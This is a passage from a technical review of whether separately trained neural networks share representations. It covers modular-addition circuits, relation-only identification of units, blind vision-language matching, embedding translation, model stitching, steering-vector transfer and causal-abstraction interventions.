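For $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, five frequencies are enough when $n=59$ and nine when $n=5{,}900$. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained Clock, Pizza and plain feed-forward networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input vectors learn all of the roughly $n/2$ frequencies. The mathematics also assumes that each neuron follows a single cosine wave. They checked this assumption across architectures, depths, seeds and moduli but did not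 derive it from training.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator that takes pictures of two numbers and produces a picture of their sum. Like the classifiers described above, the generator uses periodic features and the trigonometric identities for adding angles.

### How the level of description changes the answer

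Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which networks can be alike: what they compute, the steps they use, the information they represent, and the individual components that carry out the computation. The second level is too coarse for modular addition, because it covers both the abstract algorithm and the choice between Clock and Pizza.

| What one compares | Does it recur? |
|---|---|
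| Answers | Yes, in networks that have learned the task |
| Cosine-wave neurons whose active sets overlap at the answer | Yes, in the architectures that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| The way the two inputs are combined | It depends on attention and width, and one network may use both ways |
| The frequencies | They vary with the seed |
| Which numbers are neighbours in the input vectors | It varies, because it depends on the frequencies |

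Chughtai and colleagues reported "mixed evidence" for universality and McCracken and colleagues reported a universal algorithm, but these findings do not contradict each other about modular addition. Researchers do disagree about whether networks that combine reorderings multiply matrices or use cosets, and these two mechanisms predict different neuron activities. McCracken and colleagues suggest that approximate cosets could unify the group tasks too, but they offer this as a conjecture to test.

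A more abstract description fits more networks but gives less information about each one. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network's inputs to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, whereas a Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The abstract algorithm covers both networks, so knowing it isn't enough to predict which of them will fail on those inputs.

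## Identifying units and items from their relations alone

The similarity scores described so far require the researcher to know in advance which rows of the two networks' activation tables represent the same image. In a stricter test, the researcher starts with two similarity matrices whose rows are in unrelated orders and has to match the rows using only the numbers in the matrices.

A high paired score does not guarantee that items can be identified from their relations. Two networks that sort inputs into the same five categories but have no other structure in common can have distances that correlate at 0.88, as in the example of the colour categories. Nobody could identify a single input from those distances, because every category is about equally far from every other and the inputs within a category are interchangeable. Null calibration doesn't rule out such cases, because it only requires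 the true pairing to score higher than about 95 per cent of random shuffles. Identification requires the true pairing to score higher than every other pairing, including those that swap only two similar items.

### Scrambled digit classifiers

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, applied this test to the units of a network rather than its inputs. Theories of consciousness on which a brain state determines its own content motivated the work, but the experiment uses small classifiers of handwritten digits. Each has 784 input units (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 units each and ten output units (one per digit). Lässig trained 1,000 networks with standard backpropagation and 1,000 with 20 per cent dropout in the hidden layers, and left another 1,000 untrained as a control.

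Every output unit has 50 incoming weights, one from each unit in the last hidden layer. For each pair of output units, Lässig computed the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. These cosines form a 10 × 10 table that, like a similarity matrix of inputs, can be compared across networks regardless of the order or number of their hidden units.

The test then has four steps.

1. Average the tables of five networks whose output units have known digits. This gives a reference table, $G_{\text{ref}}$.
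2. Shuffle the output units of a test network and compute its table, $G_{\text{test}}$.
3. Try all $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ orderings of the shuffled units and keep the one that brings the table closest to the reference:

$$\hat\sigma=\arg\min_{\sigma}\,\lVert G_{\text{ref}}-P_\sigma\,G_{\text{test}}\,P_\sigma^\top\rVert_F$$

4. Count how many units this ordering assigns to the right digit.

Here $P_\sigma$ is the matrix that puts the units in the order $\sigma$. A random ordering places 10 per cent of the units correctly on average. Lässig ran the search on ten test networks. Lässig also trained a small Transformer on 800 networks to predict the digit of one unit from the table, and tested it on the other 200.

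| Training of the classifiers | Search over all orderings | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | 75% |
| Standard | 38% | 25% |
| None | 12% | 10% |

The dropout and standard networks recognised digits almost equally well, so this difference can't be inferred from their accuracy. Lässig examined one network of each kind more closely. In the dropout network, the correct ordering fitted the reference much better than any other, while in the standard network many wrong orderings fitted nearly as well as the correct one. Lässig suggests that dropout stops output units from depending on a few hidden units, so similar digits share features and therefore weights, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

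Lässig reports in an earlier paper, *Consciousness and Unambiguous Representations*, that the decoder did not learn to find relations in the raw weights within the available training time, so it received the cosines instead.

### Controls and input positions

With only two output units, the search stayed at chance, 50 per cent, because two units have a single cosine between them and swapping them leaves it unchanged. Lässig then used larger subsets of the dropout networks' output units and found that accuracy relative to chance rose steadily, reaching ten times chance with all ten. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that richer structures are less ambiguous. Perfect accuracy is three times chance with three units and ten times chance with ten, so the ratio would rise even if accuracy were perfect throughout.

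Another control gave the trained decoder only the target unit's cosines with the other nine units, not the cosines among those nine, and accuracy fell substantially. Identifying a unit's digit therefore depends partly on how the other units relate to one another.

Lässig also took the reference from one architecture and the test networks from another, using hidden layers of 50 and 50 units, 25 and 25 units, or a single layer of 100. Matching worked well in all nine combinations of reference and test architecture. All three designs are small, fully connected classifiers of the same digits, so the result doesn't extend to networks of different kinds.

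In the last experiment, Lässig turned to the 784 input units, which are too many for a search over orderings, and trained a decoder to predict how far each unit's pixel lies from the centre of the image. The decoder explained 84.4 per cent of the variance for standard networks, 69.5 per cent for dropout networks and none for untrained ones. Dropout had helped with the output units but made the input units harder to place, and Lässig leaves the reason open.

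Distance from the centre is only part of a pixel's position, since a pixel ten steps to the left of the centre and one ten steps above it are equally far away. Pixels near the edge of these images are almost always blank, so training is unlikely to relate their weights to particular digits. A decoder could recognise such units without any finer map of the image, which may explain some of the success.

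### Ambiguity as entropy

Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation as the conditional entropy $H(I\mid R)$, where $I$ is the interpretation and $R$ the representation. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a unit could stand for any of ten digits with equal probability, the uncertainty is $\log_2 10\approx 3.32$ bits, and if its relations leave only one possibility, it is zero. The ambiguity reduction score is the fraction of the maximum that the relations remove:

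$$\mathrm{ARS}=1-\frac{H(I\mid R,C)}{H_{\max}}$$

$C$ stands for the context that the decoder already has, such as the fact that the units represent digits.

The experiment gives an accuracy $A$ rather than a probability for each digit, so Lässig uses Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty is compatible with a given accuracy. For $K$ possible answers, the limit is

$$H\le h(A)+(1-A)\log_2(K-1)$$

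where $h(A)=-A\log_2 A-(1-A)\log_2(1-A)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the other term is the uncertainty about the true answer when it is wrong. For standard networks, $A=0.383$ and $K=10$. The first term is 0.96 bits and the second is $0.617\times 3.17\approx 1.96$, which add up to 2.92 bits. The score is therefore at least $1-2.92/3.32\approx 0.12$. For dropout networks it is 1, and for untrained networks 0.001.

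The scores for input positions, 0.65 for standard networks and 0.42 for dropout networks, are not comparable with these. Distance is continuous, and the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. Lässig rescales the distances to have a variance of 1. If they were measured in pixels, the same $R^2$ of 0.844 would give a score of about 0.33 instead of 0.65. On Lässig's scale, an $R^2$ of 0.95 would give 1.06, but a fraction of uncertainty removed cannot exceed 1. The $R^2$ values are better evidence.

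### Why symmetry matters

A structure is symmetric if its items can be reordered without changing any of the relations between them. A method that uses only these relations cannot distinguish the items that are swapped.

| Distances A–B, B–C, A–C | Orderings that fit perfectly | Items the distances identify |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 6 | None |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.5 | 2 | B |
| 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 | 1 | A, B and C |

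In the middle row, B is the only item at distance 1.0 from both others, so its position is unique. A and C can be swapped without changing any distance, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about each of them no matter how precise the measurements are.

Trained networks are rarely exactly symmetric, but a near-symmetry can be just as harmful. Suppose the reference has the distances in the last row, and a second network has 1.15, 1.05 and 1.5 for the same pairs. The squared differences add up to 0.045 when A, B and C are matched correctly, but to only 0.005 when A and C are swapped, so the search would return the wrong matching.

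Matching items by distances alone can give a perfect fit in which every match is wrong. For example, matching XOR type 2 to type 5 this way pairs the same-sign inputs of one with the mixed-sign inputs of the other, so all four assignments are wrong. In modular addition, the numbers of a 12-hour clock lie evenly around a circle, and 24 orderings (twelve rotations, each with or without a reflection) preserve every distance. Using more frequencies doesn't help, because adding the same amount to every number rotates all the circles at once and leaves the distances unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the distances which input vector stands for 0.

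*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn by relating two views of the same scene. It proves that if two modalities depict one world and their training pairs link the same states of that world, the solutions learned from each modality differ only by a rotation, which is a continuous symmetry. Someone without matched items must then find the rotation from the shapes of the two clouds of activation vectors. If each cloud has equal variance in every direction, rotating it leaves those variances unchanged, so only finer features, such as uneven clusters, can determine the rotation.

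### The contribution of the labelled reference

Lässig concludes that relational structure alone completely determines what each neuron in the dropout networks represents. The experiment does not show this, because it relied on a labelled reference from networks trained on the same ten digits. Without that reference, the 10 × 10 table would contain only cosines between unnamed units, which could stand for digits, garments or anything else with similar relations. Max Newman similarly argued in 1928 that structure alone does not determine which things have it.

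Lässig accepts that the experiments measure ambiguity in a known context. A decoder distinguished networks trained on digits from networks trained on pictures of clothing, with 99.8 per cent accuracy for networks trained with dropout and 84.3 per cent for standard training, which suggests that networks also carry information about the context. But the decoder only had to choose between two datasets, and it had already seen labelled examples of both. Lässig proposes training a universal decoder on many kinds of network so that it could infer the context from their structure, but nobody has built one yet.

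The small number of test networks is another limit. If matching failed in a quarter of all dropout networks, ten successes in a row would still happen about 6 per cent of the time. But the experiment does show that dropout training reproduces the relations among output weights from seed to seed precisely enough to single out one ordering among 3.6 million, which is a stricter test than most paired similarity scores provide.

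### Gromov-Wasserstein alignment and blind matching

Gromov-Wasserstein alignment is the general form of this search. Let $D_{ij}$ be the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in one system and $D'_{kl}$ the distance between items $k$ and $l$ in the other. The method looks for a plan $\Gamma$, where $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the share of item $i$ that it assigns to item $k$, that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

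A term is large when the plan matches two nearby items to two distant ones. If the plan must be one-to-one, the sum is proportional to the squared difference between tables that Lässig minimised, but with distances instead of cosines. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) uses the method to compare deep networks with people's judgements of objects, because RSA assumes the correspondence between objects is already known. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) reports both the share of correct matches and ordinary correlations for colour similarities from people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

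Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, applied it to 32 vision models and 27 language models. For each class of objects, such as cats or lorries, they averaged a vision model's vectors for images of the class and a language model's vectors for sentences naming it. They then tested whether distances alone could match the image classes to the names. With ten classes, most pairs of models did better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. The best vision model, DINOv2, matched 80 per cent of the classes on CIFAR-10 with one language model, and all ten classes on the related set CINIC-10 with another.

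Matching can fail because the solver misses the best-fitting plan or because that plan is itself wrong, and only the second kind of failure concerns the representations. Finding the best plan is very hard in general, and solvers often stop at one that no small change improves but that is far from the best. In one ten-class comparison, a standard Gromov-Wasserstein solver never found the best plan and matched 34 per cent of the classes correctly, while two others, including Schnaus and colleagues' solver, always found it and matched every class. The second kind of failure occurred with DINOv2 and another language model on CIFAR-10, where the Gromov-Wasserstein criterion gave an average accuracy of 69.5 per cent, compared with 63.5 for CKA and 59.0 for neighbour overlap.

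On sets of 100 classes, matching worked for some subsets of fewer than 40 classes and got worse as the subsets grew. The researchers chose these subsets by computing which classes the two models represent most similarly, which requires knowing the true pairing. So the larger tests show that matchable subsets exist, but someone without labels would not know which classes to choose.

They also found that shuffling the pairs lowers the similarity even when language models are compared with untrained vision networks or raw pixels, although the similarity is smaller to begin with. Photographs of animals often share a green background, for example, which makes some related classes alike even in raw pixels. Some of the relations that make blind matching possible may therefore come from the photographs rather than from anything the vision model learned.

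*RankAlign* (Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan, 2026) matches classes by the rank order of their similarities instead of the numerical values. The earlier example of four inputs, with activities 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one network and 0, 1, 10 and 100 in the other, shows why this can help. After dividing each network's distances by its largest, the squared differences nearly tie, adding up to 0.290 for the correct matching and 0.295 if A and B are swapped in one network. With distances replaced by their ranks from 1 to 6, the totals are 0 and 4. Zhao and colleagues prove that their method recovers the classes when the rank orders agree exactly and remains stable when they agree partially. They also report better and steadier matching across a range of models. Ranks don't remove symmetry, however, because items with interchangeable distances also have interchangeable ranks.

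### Translating between text-embedding models

Two text-embedding models generally assign unrelated coordinates to the same passage. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained translators between pairs of these models without any matched passages. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million vectors from each model, computed from different texts. It trains the translator to produce vectors that another network cannot distinguish from genuine ones, to recover the original vector after translating there and back, and to preserve the dot products between passages' vectors.

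vec2vec was tested by translating a passage's vector and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the other model was the same passage. Accuracy was between 82 and 100 per cent. Three of the five models in the main comparison share the BERT architecture, and their untranslated vectors already matched one another in at least 99 per cent of cases, so these pairs provide little evidence. The other pairs are more informative because their untranslated vectors did no better than chance, while vec2vec still reached 82 to 100 per cent.

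Gromov-Wasserstein and related solvers found almost no correct matches between models with different architectures, even though their task was easier because both sides had the same 8,192 passages. Since vec2vec succeeded on these pairs, the failure doesn't show that the models lack a common structure. But vec2vec doesn't test relations alone, because its translator is a nonlinear network and learns from the overall distribution of the vectors as well as their dot products.

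The method fails in several conditions:

- On medical records, which differ greatly from the question-and-answer texts in training, accuracy between different architectures ranged from 1 to 60 per cent.
- To and from CLIP, it ranged from 0 to 72 per cent.
- With 10,000 vectors instead of a million from one of the models, accuracy in one test fell from 92 to 1 per cent. With 50,000 it was 81 per cent.
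- Between models with different architectures, only 3 of 15 random starts reached 80 per cent accuracy within the time allowed, against 14 of 15 for models with the same architecture.

Jha and colleagues report the best result from several starts, so their high figures describe a successful search rather than a typical one. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, report another method that performs as well as supervised alignment with little or no supervision, including at matching words across languages.

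### Single pictures and captions

Matching single images to captions is harder than matching ten class averages. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) attempts it with GeoWarP, which fits one rotation between a vision model and a language model. GeoWarP first sorts each model's vectors into 30 clusters and pairs the cluster centres to maximise their CKA. It repeats this 30 times with different samples and combines the results into a rough matching. Then it alternates between finding the rotation that best fits the current matches and finding the best one-to-one matches under that rotation. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies a similar procedure to brain recordings from different people.

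The images and captions used for fitting came from separate halves of a collection, so no image was included with its own caption. The error is the share of captions that rank above an image's true caption, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Over 21 pairs of models, GeoWarP averaged 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, an older geometric method, while vec2vec was generally close to chance. CLIP, which learned from 400 million matched pairs, scores 0.0006. Among 1,000 captions, an error of 0.154 means that about 154 wrong ones rank above the right one, so the rotation recovers broad topics but seldom the exact caption. This fits the conclusion of Koepke and colleagues that vision and language models share mainly coarse structure.

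GeoWarP succeeded most often where the paired CKA between the two models was high. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that part of the mismatch will persist at any scale. They find that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations, and they trace this to the data.

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, improved the result by adding more encoders (models that turn inputs into vectors). Their ConsensusAlign method runs seven vision encoders on the same images and three text encoders on the same captions. It merges the vision encoders' vectors into one space and the text encoders' into another, then fits a single rotation between the two. It uses known correspondences within each modality but none between images and text. When each pair of encoders was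 fitted separately, the error exceeded 0.05, their threshold for failure, in 68 of 105 cases. The merged version failed in none, and the mean error fell from 0.146 to 0.0099. An error of 0.0099 would still leave about 400 wrong captions ranked ahead of the right one in a collection of 40,000.

Merging seems to help by making the two geometries more alike. The merged spaces had a CKA of 0.73, while the individual pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. Simply reducing every encoder to the same number of dimensions still left 13 of 21 pairs failing.

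Yin and colleagues also found that the fitting score can be high when the matches are wrong, as in the three-item example where the swapped arrangement fitted better. To detect failures without matched pairs, they fit maps for other pairs of encoders that include neither encoder under test, then check whether those maps choose the same captions. The check detected failures on this collection, but encoders that all distort the geometry in the same way could still agree on a wrong answer.

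## Swapping parts and transferring changes between networks

In Theiss and colleagues' XOR networks, an added neuron changed the similarity matrix without affecting the output. Such activity can also recur in every training run. Suppose one neuron in a layer ranges from 0 to 1 and determines the output, while a second tracks image brightness, ranges from 0 to 100 and has no effect on the output. Because brightness comes straight from the input, every run could have a neuron like the second one. The runs' similarity matrices would then match almost perfectly, but the match would mostly reflect brightness, which none of the networks uses to produce its output.

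Researchers can test whether a neuron affects a network's output by changing its activity while the network runs. This intervention might show that raising one neuron's activity from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the output, while raising another's from 20 to 80 does not. Researchers can also insert activations or a direction from one network into another and check whether they have the effect they would expect if the networks shared structure.

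### Stitching two networks together

Stitching joins the early layers of one network, A, to the late layers of another, B.

1. Choose a layer in each network.
2. Run the same inputs through both networks and record the activations of the two layers.
3. Keep the weights of both networks fixed and fit a simple map, usually linear or affine, from A's activations to B's.
4. On new inputs, run A up to its chosen layer, apply the map, and run B from its chosen layer to the end.
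5. Compare the performance of this hybrid with that of A and B alone.

If a simple map is enough, B's late layers can use what A's early layers computed. The idea goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi's 2015 work on image networks, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak revisited it in 2021 to compare representations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied it to pairs of language models from the same family. They fitted one affine map in each direction by minimising the squared error between mapped and real activations, with a penalty that encouraged the two maps to undo each other. The table gives the loss on new text, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct next token. A lower loss is better.

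| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Early layers of smaller, late layers of larger | Early layers of larger, late layers of smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six hybrids work, but each does worse than both of its parents. The best hybrid, which joins GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, predicts about as well as GPT-2 small alone. In the worst Gemma hybrid, the typical probability of the correct token is 60 per cent lower than in the 9B model. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for a weak form of universality, in which models of different sizes share features if they are trained on the same data.

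They also mapped activations from the smaller model to the larger and back, which barely raised the loss (from 3.60 to 3.62 for Pythia 70M). This is weaker evidence of a common structure than the hybrids are, because almost any linear map into a larger space can be inverted on the points it reaches. A round trip can therefore succeed even if the larger model could not use the mapped activations.

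Because the maps are affine, they can also convert a sparse autoencoder for the smaller model into one for the larger. The converted autoencoders were worse than ones trained directly on the larger model, but training that started from them used 30 to 50 per cent less computation. Chen and colleagues then separated features that respond to structure from those that respond to meaning by rewriting sentences to change their meaning but keep their structure. The structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while the features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly.

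### How a stitch can succeed between unlike networks

Some of the hybrid's performance can come from the map itself. If network A gives every input a different activation vector, a lookup table from A's vectors to B's will stitch the two networks perfectly on those inputs, whatever A has learned. Researchers therefore restrict the map to a simple form and test the hybrid on inputs they didn't use to fit the map.

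Even with these precautions, a hybrid can perform well when the two networks rely on different cues. Suppose that A tells bananas from tomatoes by colour and B by shape, and that in the training photographs every banana is yellow and long and every tomato is red and round. Because colour and shape always go together in these photographs, a linear map that turns "yellow" into "long" and "red" into "round" lets the hybrid classify them all correctly, along with new photographs of the same kind. But if the input is a red banana, the map turns A's "red" into "round" and B's late layers output "tomato", whereas B on its own would have output "banana".

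Ordinary test accuracy can't reveal the difference because the cues agree on ordinary test inputs. A better test uses inputs on which the cues conflict and checks whether the hybrid gives the same answers as both parents. A successful stitch also shows only that B's late layers can use the information in A's activations, and A's own late layers might ignore it.

### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

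Stitching needs a new map for every pair of networks. Moschella and colleagues avoided this in 2022 with relative representations. They choose a few inputs as anchors and describe every other input by the cosine similarity between its activation vector and each anchor's. This description is one row of a similarity matrix with only the anchors' columns, so it has one number per anchor, however wide the layer is.

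The table shows one input and two anchors in three versions of a two-neuron layer. The last version applies the rescaling $G=\mathrm{diag}(1/3,\,3)$ from the linear network that copies its input.

| Version of the layer | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Input | Cosines with anchors 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| Rotated by 90° and tripled | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | (−2.4, 1.8) | 0.60 and 0.80 |
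| Rescaled by $G$ | (0.33, 0) | (0, 3) | (0.2, 2.4) | 0.08 and 1.00 |

Rotating or uniformly scaling a network's activations does not change their relative representation. A researcher can therefore train late layers on one network's relative representations and then feed them another network's, without fitting a map between the two. This method is called zero-shot stitching. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, applies it to image reconstruction, text and image classification, and networks trained by reinforcement learning.

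Unlike blind matching, the method requires known pairs of corresponding items, though only for the anchors. It also assumes that networks differ mainly by rotation and scaling, which isn't true of the copying network and its rescaled version. Maiorca's later methods use other relations, including distances.

Angles may be more reliable in Transformers than the copying network suggests, because many Transformers divide an activation vector by its length before a layer receives it. For the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the layer receives (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). If $G$ is applied before the division and $G^{-1}$ after it, the layer instead receives (3, 0) and (0.33, 0.33). The first vector is three times too long and the second is less than half its proper length. Because the error varies with the input, no linear step can correct it for all inputs. Murphy and Brostow (2026) prove in *The Platonic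 Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that the only linear changes of coordinates the next layer can compensate for are rotations and reflections combined with uniform scaling. The function of such a network therefore fixes its angles. Two separately trained networks could still have different angles, so whether they match has to be tested by experiment.

### Carrying a direction from one network to another

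Steering means adding a vector to a layer's activations to push the output towards some behaviour. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples, such as French and English sentences. To transfer it, a researcher fits a map between the networks on other data, applies the map to the vector, and adds the result to the second network's activations. The effect of the second network's own steering vector indicates how large the transferred vector's effect could be. A random vector, or a map fitted to shuffled pairs of activations, provides a baseline.

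*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) gave an early method for transferring changes between language models. It steers a model with a matrix $W$ instead of a vector. To transfer $W$ to a second model, it uses $H^\top WH$, where $H$ is a linear map from the second model's word vectors to the first's. This method transferred a matrix learned on GPT-2 large to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports transfer from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, provided that the models' output vectors have similar orientations.

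Affine maps raise a technical question. Such a map turns $h$ into $Ah+p$, so the difference between two activations becomes

$$(Ah_1+p)-(Ah_2+p)=A(h_1-h_2)$$

and the offset $p$ cancels. Chen and colleagues accordingly leave it out when they transfer a steering vector. The formula in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which uses small models to steer larger ones, keeps it. Every transferred vector then includes the same $p$, whatever behaviour it is for, and steering with $p$ alone would show how much this contributes.

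Transferred directions often work, but some work much better than others. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make a model answer in a given language and mapped them between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The transferred vectors did about as well as the model's own for some languages but had almost no effect for others. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors transferred from another model using a rotation scored an average of 5.6 points lower than the model's own on a measure of how faithfully the output followed the intended concept.

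*VERS* (2026) maps a direction from a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters into larger models of the same Qwen3 family, up to one with 235 billion. At every size, the direction shortened the written reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs that expressed doubt, though the strength of the intervention had to be adjusted for each model. Two networks trained on the 1.7B model, one that puts an activation vector into words and one that rebuilds the vector from those words, reproduced 63 per cent of the variation in that model's activations but only 33 to 39 per cent in the larger models. A direction can therefore have the same effect in two models even when much of the rest of their activations does not transfer.

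Without a map, a direction moved between even closely related models keeps only part of its effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swaps steering vectors that improve reasoning between a base model and further-trained versions of it. In one family, vectors from the version trained to follow instructions gave the base model 38 per cent of the gain it got from its own vectors, and vectors from the version trained on mathematics gave it 32 per cent.

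### One rotation for many words

Most of these experiments stay within one model family. Murphy and Brostow transferred directions between families and between kinds of data, with a definition of direction that depends on what the network does with it. For each word $t$ and layer $\ell$, they compute

$$v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score word $t$ at the output, and $J_\ell$ is a matrix that records how small changes at layer $\ell$ alter the final layer's activations at that position and later ones, averaged over many texts. The vector $v_t$ is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word. A similarity matrix of these vectors compares how two models respond to changes, whereas the matrices in earlier sections compared activations.

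For 1,456 words and 207 pairs of language models from different families, the average CKA between these matrices rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. When the words were shuffled, the average was 0.002. Much of the agreement comes from the output vectors, which gave a CKA of 0.64 on their own. Resetting all the layers to random weights while keeping the trained output vectors gave 0.57, so the trained layers added about 0.21.

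Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they measured each transferred vector's side effects on 2,499 other words and correlated them with the side effects of the second model's own vector. They then carried vectors from language models into three kinds of network that handle images: Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures; SDXL, which generates them; and classifiers trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object without text. In most rows, the control is a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs.

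| Where the vector goes | Measure | Rotated vector | Best linear map | Network's own vector | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, middle layer | Correlation of side effects | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 by definition | 0 or below |
| Language models, late layer | Correlation of side effects | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 by definition | 0 or below |
| Qwen3-VL, half of a picture | Answers naming the new object | 92% | – | 100% | 0% |
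| SDXL | Pictures showing the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% | 0.2% or below |
| Image classifiers | Rise in the log-odds of the class | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 | 0.06 |
| Language models, from image classifiers | Rise in the log-odds of the word | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 | −0.01 |

In the Qwen3-VL test, the picture showed two dogs side by side. Adding the rotated difference between "elephant" and "dog" to the part of the network that handles one half of the picture changed the answer for that half only. Because the rotation came from other words, this result means that a held-out word has a similar position relative to those words in both models, and that the second model's output depends on that position.

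The results from output vectors alone limit how much of the transfer can be attributed to the inner layers. In the language models, a linear map between output vectors gave a correlation of 0.68, close to the rotation's 0.72 in late layers, though the gap was much wider near the start of the networks. In Qwen3-VL, using only output vectors succeeded 78 per cent of the time on full pictures, compared with 84 per cent for the full method. Rotations fitted to ordinary activations also transferred well between language models, with a correlation of 0.81.

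The transfer to image classifiers is mostly coarse. It raised the log-odds of the right class by 3.1, which multiplies the odds by about 20, but the classifiers' own vectors achieve more than four times that increase in log-odds. About two-thirds of the transferred rise also appeared in related classes, such as other breeds of dog. The intended class rose more than any of its related classes in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. This fits the evidence from neighbour overlap that vision and language models share broad distinctions more than fine ones.

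Murphy and Brostow also found networks whose activations agree with those of language models but whose responses to change do not. With a simple classifier added, the response directions of DINOv2 and its successor had a neighbour overlap of 0.140 with those of language models, lower than the 0.174 for the same design with random layers. Comparing only activations would have suggested that these networks share the structure.

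### Swapping the steps of an algorithm

Two networks may compute their answers differently even if a direction has the same effect in both. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network carries out a particular algorithm, and researchers apply it by testing the algorithm's intermediate steps one at a time. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task from animal psychology. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm decides whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then compares the two results.

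The test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but set the part that is supposed to hold an intermediate result to the value it has on another input, the source. They then compare the network's answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

| Input | First pair | Second pair | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
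| Base | A, A | C, C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source | A, D | C, E | No | No | Yes |
| Base with the first result from the source | – | – | No | Yes | No |

The answer is yes for both the base input and the source input, so a network that outputs no after the swap must store the first result separately from the final answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

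A trained network rarely keeps an intermediate result in a neat group of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, therefore allows a one-to-one translation of the network's activations, called the alignment map $\phi$, before the comparison. The researcher applies $\phi$ to a layer, swaps some of the resulting numbers, applies $\phi^{-1}$, and lets the network continue. Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ so that the network's answers match the algorithm's. The original version of this method limits $\phi$ to a rotation or reflection, which was enough to find the matching algorithm in a small network that had learned the task with the two pairs.

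### Why the map needs limits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any one-to-one function, the test excludes almost nothing. Their theorem covers every algorithm that solves the task and every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation vector in any layer.
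- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If every input produces a distinct vector, the vector identifies the input, and a sufficiently complex $\phi$ can compute the algorithm's intermediate results for that input. After the swap, some activation vector always leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and $\phi^{-1}$ can supply it. The lookup table that stitches any two networks together relies on the same freedom to make the map as complex as needed.

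For example, a small circuit in Geiger, Harding and Icard's paper computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer, but never whether the second pair matches. Those two results determine the missing one. If the first pair matches and the answer is yes, for instance, the second pair must match too. A one-to-one recoding can therefore replace the final answer with whether the second pair matches, and the circuit then appears to contain both of the algorithm's steps. A rotation cannot do this, because whether two yes-or-no values agree is not a weighted sum of them.

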